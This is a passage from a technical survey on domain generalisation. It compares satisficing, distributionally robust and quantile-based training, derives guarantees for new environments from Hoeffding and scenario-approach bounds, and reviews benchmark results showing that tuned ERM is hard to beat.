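Satisficing lowers the coefficient that multiplies the distance, while a fixed radius shortens the distance itself. The drawback of the radius is the amount by which the worst loss in the ball exceeds the ordinary loss for the model that is best on the source.

In the regression example, with w between 0 and 3 and D = 2, the ERM term is 3 × 2 = 6. The fixed-radius terms add up to 3(2 − r) + 3r = 6 for every radius r up to 2, although the loss of the model for radius 2 never exceeds 3, so the bound does not reflect the benefit of a well-chosen radius here. The satisficing terms add up to 1.5 × 2 + 1.5 = 4.5, which is the exact worst loss.

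Li, Mao and colleagues compare a fixed radius with satisficing, and favour the fixed radius when the designer knows the size of the shift but not its direction. Satisficing can have the tighter bound when the designer knows the direction but underestimates the size by enough. In their simulations of a supply network with rising demand, satisficing cost less when early orders were cheap and the assumed rise was far too small. This advantage shrank as early orders became more expensive, and the fixed radius cost less when the assumed rise was too large.

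### Changing the weights instead of the examples

For a neural network, the Wasserstein limit requires a search for the most harmful change to every example, which is the difficult step in adversarial training. Yan, Zhou and Guo (2024), in *On the KL-Divergence-based Robust Satisficing Model*, avoid the search by replacing the Wasserstein distance with the KL divergence. The opponent can then only change the weights of existing examples, and the infinitely many limits reduce to

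k · log( (1/n) Σ_i exp(ℓ(z_i)/k) ) ≤ τ

If half the examples have a loss of 0 and half a loss of 1, the average is 0.5, and a threshold τ of 0.6 requires k ≈ 1.22. A smaller k gives high-loss examples more influence. For any model and k that meet the limit, the share of training examples whose loss exceeds τ by more than a is below exp(−a/k). At k = 0.5, fewer than 14% of the examples can have a loss that exceeds τ by more than 1.

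Yan and colleagues also split the divergence into two parts, one for changes in the proportions of groups and one for changes within each group, each with its own fragility. This lets a designer guard more strongly against a different mix of hospitals than against different patients within a hospital. But the KL divergence is infinite for any distribution that gives positive probability to examples absent from the data, so the limit does not constrain the loss at a new hospital whose stain appears in none of the training images.

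## Do limits met in training hold in a new environment?

Whether a loss limit holds on new data depends on how those data relate to the training data. Held-out examples can confirm that the limit holds for new patients at the same hospitals. If a new hospital is drawn at random from the same population as the training hospitals, the number of training hospitals matters more than the number of patients. No amount of training data can guarantee the limit at a hospital that may differ in any way.

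### New data from the same environments

Take a model that is already fixed, losses between 0 and 1, and n new labelled examples from each of m environments. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that the true risk in one environment exceeds the measured risk by more than t is at most exp(−2nt²). The chance that this happens in any of the m environments is at most m times as large. Setting it equal to δ gives

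t = √( log(m/δ) / (2n) )

With 10 environments, 1,000 examples from each and δ = 0.05, the margin t is about 0.051. If every measured risk is at most 0.149, we can be 95% confident that every true risk is at most 0.2. Increasing the number of environments to 1,000 would raise the margin only to 0.07, but having 10 environments with 100 examples each would raise it to 0.16, so the risk limit is hardest to check in environments with little data.

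The examples must also be independent, but images cut from the same slide are not. In the tumour data, each hospital supplied ten slides. If we count each slide's average loss as one observation, ten new slides from each of three hospitals give a margin of 0.45, no matter how many images we cut from them.

Choosing a model with the held-out data also widens the margin. If a designer compares 20 models on the same examples, the bound must cover 200 combinations of model and environment, and the margin rises from 0.051 to 0.064. Training searches far more models, and a large network can fit its training data perfectly, so a limit met on the training data alone is weak evidence. *Constrained Learning with Universally Learnable Concept Classes* proves that for very rich classes no sample size is large enough for every distribution, even without constraints.

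### Mixtures and what lies beyond them

Limits that hold in every environment also hold for mixtures. If a share q_e of the new data comes from environment e, the risk is

Σ_e q_e R_e(f) ≤ Σ_e q_e τ_e

If the thresholds in two training domains are 0.1 and 0.3, an equal mixture of the domains has a risk of at most 0.2. The same reasoning covers a change in the proportions of patients, but not a hospital with a new stain, because its data are not a mixture of the data from the old hospitals.

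Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, go further by allowing negative weights. They minimise the largest weighted sum of the training risks, where the weights add up to 1 and each is at least −κ. The worst choice puts −κ on every environment except the one with the highest risk, so the objective is

(1 + mκ) max_e R_e(f) − κ Σ_e R_e(f)

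At κ = 0 this is the worst-case risk. As κ grows, differences between the risks count for more, and in the limit all the risks must be equal.

The coloured digits show why this can help. A classifier based on colour has error rates of 10% and 20% in the two training domains, and one based on shape has 25% in both, so only the colour classifier meets a limit of 20% in each domain. The test domain, where the colours are mostly reversed, corresponds to a weight of −7 on the first training domain and 8 on the second. The colour classifier's error rate there is 8 × 0.2 − 7 × 0.1 = 0.9, while the shape classifier's is still 0.25. The shape classifier has the lower extrapolated objective when κ exceeds 0.5.

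Krueger and colleagues found that a penalty on the variance of the risks worked better than the min-max version in their experiments. On the coloured digits, the penalty reached 68.7% accuracy in the test domain, compared with 22.3% for group DRO and 17.1% for ERM. Its training accuracy was 71.5%, compared with 88.9% for group DRO. At least some of these figures come from settings tuned on the test domain. When the researchers chose settings using only data from the training domains, the penalty averaged 52.1% over the three possible test domains and ERM averaged 52.0%.

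Extrapolation raises training risk by design, but the increase can be pointless when noise differs between environments. Suppose the labels in environment 2 of the running example have a variance of 8. The risks (w − 1)² and (w − 3)² + 8 are equal at w = 4, where both are 9. At w = 3 they are 4 and 8, so equalising the risks makes the model worse in both environments. Krueger and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't distinguish underfitting from noise, and it did poorly in their simulations with unequal noise. Negative weights can also produce negative probabilities, in which case the extrapolated risk doesn't correspond to any possible environment.

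### New environments drawn at random

Suppose instead that the training environments are a random sample from a population of environments, and that the next one comes from the same population. The scenario approach, which control engineers use for uncertain constraints, then gives a guarantee without any knowledge of the population. For a convex problem with d variables and N sampled environments, the expected chance that a new environment breaks its limit is at most

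d / (N + 1)

To see why, suppose we solve the problem with N + 1 environments. An environment is decisive if removing its limit changes the solution. A convex problem with a unique solution has at most d decisive environments, so an environment picked at random is decisive with probability at most d/(N + 1). If it isn't decisive, solving the problem without it gives the same solution, which therefore meets the omitted environment's limit.

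With 2 variables and 19 environments, the bound is 10%, and the running example can attain it. This happens if the labels in each environment all equal some number c, drawn from a continuous distribution. The min-max problem in epigraph form has two variables, w and t, and its solution puts w halfway between the smallest and the largest c. A twentieth environment exceeds the worst training loss only if its c lies outside that range. It is as likely as any of the other 19 to have the smallest c, and likewise the largest, so the chance is 2/20.

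This is an average over possible samples of environments, and an unlucky sample can do worse. With 19 training environments, there is up to an 8% chance that more than a fifth of new environments would break the limit. It takes 46 training environments to be 95% confident that at most a tenth would break it.

For a network with a million parameters and three training domains, the bound is 250,000, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. The problem also isn't convex, but *Chance-constrained Unit Commitment via the Scenario Approach* (2019) points out that the classical proofs need convexity only to limit the number of decisive constraints. A non-convex problem with few decisive constraints gets the same guarantee if it also meets a non-degeneracy condition.

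Newer bounds therefore use the number of decisive environments found after training. *Scen-Opt* (2026), a software toolbox for such problems, bases its certificate on the smallest list of scenarios that accounts for the solution. A simple version of the argument shows how this works. Suppose that training on k of the N environments alone would return the same model. If that model breaks the limit in more than a share ε of the population, the chance that it meets the limit in all the other N − k environments is at most (1 − ε)^(N−k). Allowing for every possible list and every k, we can be confident at level 1 − β that the share is at most the ε for which

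C(N, k) · (1 − ε)^(N−k) = β/N

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k environments from N. With 100 environments, 3 of them decisive, and β = 0.05, ε is 18%. With 10 decisive environments it is 35%. The number of parameters doesn't appear.

For networks, the hard part is finding a short list. *Robustness certificates in data-driven non-convex optimization with additively-uncertain constraints* (2026) warns that in a non-convex problem even a limit met with room to spare can belong to the list, and that finding the shortest list may require removing scenarios one by one and solving the problem again each time. In ordinary network training, leaving out any domain usually changes the parameters at least slightly, so all N environments are on the list and the bound is vacuous.

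One way to reduce the number of environments needed is to keep most of the network fixed. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) trains networks that certify the safety of control systems by any method, then adjusts a small set of their parameters with a linear program over sampled constraints. A hospital model with 10 adjustable parameters and a suitable convex loss would need 99 hospitals for an expected violation of at most 10%, and its fixed part would have to be trained on other data.

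Testing on held-out environments is simpler and works for any fixed model. If a tenth of all hospitals would break the limit, the chance that 29 randomly chosen ones all meet it is below 5%. If we test only three hospitals and all meet the limit, we can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 63% of hospitals would break it, which is too weak to be useful. Both figures assume that we know the risk at each tested hospital.

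Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025), in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, replace the number of parameters with a measure of how differently models can behave across domains. For a margin α, a set of domains is shattered if, for every way of splitting it in two, some model has an error below τ − α on each domain in one part and above τ on each domain in the other. The domain shattering dimension D is the size of the largest shattered set. If the hospitals are so alike that a model with an error below τ − α at one never has an error above τ at another, D is at most 1, however large the network.

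They prove that with n random training domains and probability 1 − δ, the share of new domains where the error exceeds τ is at most of order

(D log² n + log(1/δ)) / n

Dwork and colleagues state the result for the min-max solution, but their proof covers every model whose true error is below τ − α in all the training domains. It therefore applies to the constrained form with any regulariser, if the designer trains with the tighter limit τ − α and promises only τ. They also show that the rate can't in general be improved by more than a factor of log² n. Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), has no such guarantee. In their example, one model has an error of 0.3 in every domain, and another has an error of 0 in half of the domains and 0.5 in the rest. ERM picks the second model because its average error is lower, at 0.25.

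### Accepting failure in a few environments

If new environments are random, a designer may prefer a limit that holds in most of them to a looser one that holds in all. Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022), in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, propose

minimise over f and t: t, subject to P( R_e(f) ≤ t ) ≥ α

where the probability is over environments. At α = 0.9, the model may exceed t in one environment out of ten. At α = 1 this is the min-max problem, apart from environments with probability zero.

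The upper tail of the distribution is hard to estimate from a few training risks, so their algorithm fits a smooth curve that extends beyond the largest one. With a normal curve, the quantile is the mean risk plus a multiple of the standard deviation, and the multiple grows with α. The colour classifier has a mean risk of 0.15 and a standard deviation of 0.071. The shape classifier has a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of zero, so its quantile is lower once α exceeds about 0.92. Above that value, the method accepts a higher mean training risk in exchange for equal risks across domains, as risk extrapolation does.

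Eastwood and colleagues tested this on photographs from camera traps, using 243 cameras for training and 48 others for testing. The table shows the test loss.

| Method | Average | 90th percentile of cameras | Worst camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 1.31 | 2.73 | 5.25 |
| Group DRO | 1.73 | 3.36 | 5.54 |
| CORAL | 1.27 | 2.66 | 4.98 |
| Quantile, α = 0.5 | 1.11 | 2.15 | 4.11 |
| Quantile, α = 0.9 | 0.98 | 1.81 | 4.48 |
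| Quantile, α = 0.99 | 0.99 | 2.00 | 3.55 |

Group DRO minimises the worst training loss, but it had the highest loss of these methods even at the worst new camera. The quantile method had lower losses at the high percentiles without a higher average. Its loss doesn't change smoothly with α, since α = 0.75 gave a loss of 5.45 at the worst camera.

On a molecule dataset with 43,793 test domains, ERM had an average loss of 0.051 and a worst-domain loss of 16.04, compared with 0.053 and 7.16 for α = 0.99. The domains contain only 3.6 molecules on average, so chance strongly affects the worst domain's loss. The paper's figures for group DRO on this dataset can't be right, because every percentile is identical to the one for the camera traps, and the lowest loss is above 0.09 while the lowest loss for other methods is zero.

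All of these guarantees hold only if the environments are drawn at random from one population. Benchmarks often break this condition. In the tumour dataset, for example, the fifth hospital is distinctly different from the others. Eastwood and colleagues note that the test domains in WILDS tend to be harder than the training domains. In a real application, the first hospitals to volunteer may be just as unrepresentative. With the quantile form, the algorithm also selects which environments to give up, and these may be the ones the designer wanted to protect.

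### A limit on every data point

*Everywhere Learning* limits the loss at almost every data point rather than the average loss in each environment. Such a limit would hold in any new environment that produces only points that could also come from the training distribution, even if their proportions differ. If a share v of the training distribution breaks the limit, and no point is more than C times as likely in the new environment as in training, then at most a share Cv breaks it there. For example, if v = 1% and C = 20, at most 20% does.

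Training can enforce the limit only at sampled points. The theory bounds the share of new points that break the limit, but the objective can converge much more slowly. In the earlier problem of minimising (θ − 1)² with θ ≤ x, training on N samples sets θ to the smallest sampled x instead of 0. The expected chance that the next x is smaller is 1/(N + 1), the scenario bound for one variable. The table compares this chance with the error in the optimal value at a typical smallest x, for evenly spread data and for the distribution F(x) = exp(1 − 1/x), which rarely produces values near 0.

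| Samples | Expected chance that a new x breaks the limit | Error in the value, even spread | Error in the value, few x near 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 1% | 0.02 | 0.32 |
| 9,999 | 0.01% | 0.0002 | 0.19 |

The error shrinks like 1/N in one case and like 1/log N in the other. A model can thus meet nearly all its limits while its objective looks far better than that of any model that meets them all.

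The multipliers explain the difference. Each data point has its own multiplier λ(z), equal to the weight of its limit in the dual solution divided by its probability. A large λ(z) marks a point that matters a lot but seldom appears in a sample. If a hospital supplies 5% of the data and its limit has a total weight of 0.5, spread evenly over its patients, λ is 10 for each of them. In the example, the whole weight of 2 is on x = 0, so λ is unbounded. If λ never exceeds γ, then with high probability the error in the dual value is at most

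2ζ_0 + γζ

where ζ_0 and ζ are the sampling errors of the average objective and constraint losses. With both at 0.01 and γ = 10, the bound is 0.12.

Clipping the multipliers at γ during training makes this bound hold for the clipped problem, but it loosens some limits. If x is evenly spread, clipping at γ = 18 gives θ = 0.1, which breaks a tenth of the limits. Breaking only 1% of them requires γ = 198, which multiplies the sampling error ζ in the bound by 198.

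In the method's main experiment, a model predicts whether a workflow of several cooperating AI agents will solve a given coding problem. The problems come from two collections, MBPP and the much smaller HumanEval. Training gave the HumanEval examples larger multipliers. With clipping at γ = 1, accuracy was 10.0% higher than with ERM on HumanEval and 0.7% lower on MBPP. The loss was 11.2% lower on HumanEval and 41.1% higher on MBPP, where most of the increase came from examples that the model still classified correctly.

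The trade looks good for the smaller source. However, both collections were in the training data, so the experiment tests the method on new examples from known environments. It also compares the method only with ERM. Two ordinary limits, one on the average loss in each collection, might have achieved the same result.

### Environments that may differ in any way

No guarantee holds without assumptions about the new environment. A two-label classifier with a 5% error rate in one environment has a 95% error rate in another with the same inputs and every label reversed. Domain-generalisation methods therefore rely on some assumption about what stays the same, and only experiments can show whether that assumption holds.

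*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* introduced the DomainBed benchmark in 2020 and found that no algorithm beat carefully tuned ERM by a significant margin under equal conditions. Its version of ERM outperformed all earlier published results on average. Eastwood and colleagues later reported average accuracies over five of the datasets, with settings chosen on data from the training domains: 64.6% for CORAL, 64.1% for the quantile method, 63.3% for ERM and 60.9% for group DRO. Group DRO, which minimises the loss in the worst training domain, thus did worse on average in new domains than ERM, which ignores the domains. These datasets have only four or six domains each, too few to compare the tails of performance across domains.

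*ERM++* (2023) tuned ordinary training (ERM) further and outperformed all the recent specialised methods it was compared with on DomainBed. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) still calls the strength of pooled training a persistent puzzle. Its theory favours using information about the domain at prediction time, which makes sense under concept shift.

*Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent comparison, and covers models that combine several kinds of input, such as video and sound. It compares 7,402 networks trained on 95 tasks, with the same data splits and the same rule for choosing settings. The table gives accuracy averaged over the test domains, with accuracy on the worst domain in brackets. The "oracle" is a network trained on data from the test domain.

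| Task | ERM | Method with the best average | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions in kitchens, video and sound | 59.8% (57.5%) | 64.9% (59.4%) | 71.1% (60.2%) |
| Actions by humans, animals and cartoons, video and sound | 68.9% (53.4%) | 71.0% (54.8%) | 92.8% (88.5%) |
| Motor faults, vibration and sound | 69.9% (42.3%) | 78.2% (51.1%) | 99.9% (99.8%) |
| Sentiment, video, sound and text | 65.6% (63.9%) | 66.6% (66.3%) | 75.2% (73.6%) |

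Dong and colleagues call the gains over ERM marginal overall, although the gain on motor faults is more than eight points. No method was consistently the best. MBCD did best on the kitchen videos but came last on motor faults, slightly behind ERM.

In the hardest kitchen, ERM is within three points of the oracle, a network trained on that kitchen, so most of ERM's errors there have little to do with the change of domain. In the hardest motor condition, the gap is 58 points, and the best method closes only nine of them. Setting the same accuracy target for both domains would ignore this difference.

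None of the nine methods in the comparison sets a loss limit for each domain, so the results don't show how well the constrained form would perform. But they make it risky to expect a general advantage from any method. Large gains occur when a method's assumption fits the shift, as MBDG's does for differences in the colour of tissue stains.

Large pretrained models raise a different problem: their training data may already contain the "new" domain. CLIP, a network trained on images and captions from the web, does well on drawings and paintings. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) cites work by Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2024), in which CLIP's performance fell to about the level of networks trained on ImageNet photographs once such overlap was removed. In the 2025 paper's own experiments, training on a greater variety of domains improved generalisation.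 *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) took fine-tuning methods designed for robustness and tested them on harder data that CLIP was less likely to have seen. Their performance dropped significantly. A hospital is therefore a fair test of a pretrained tumour detector in a new environment only if the hospital's slides were also absent from the pretraining data.
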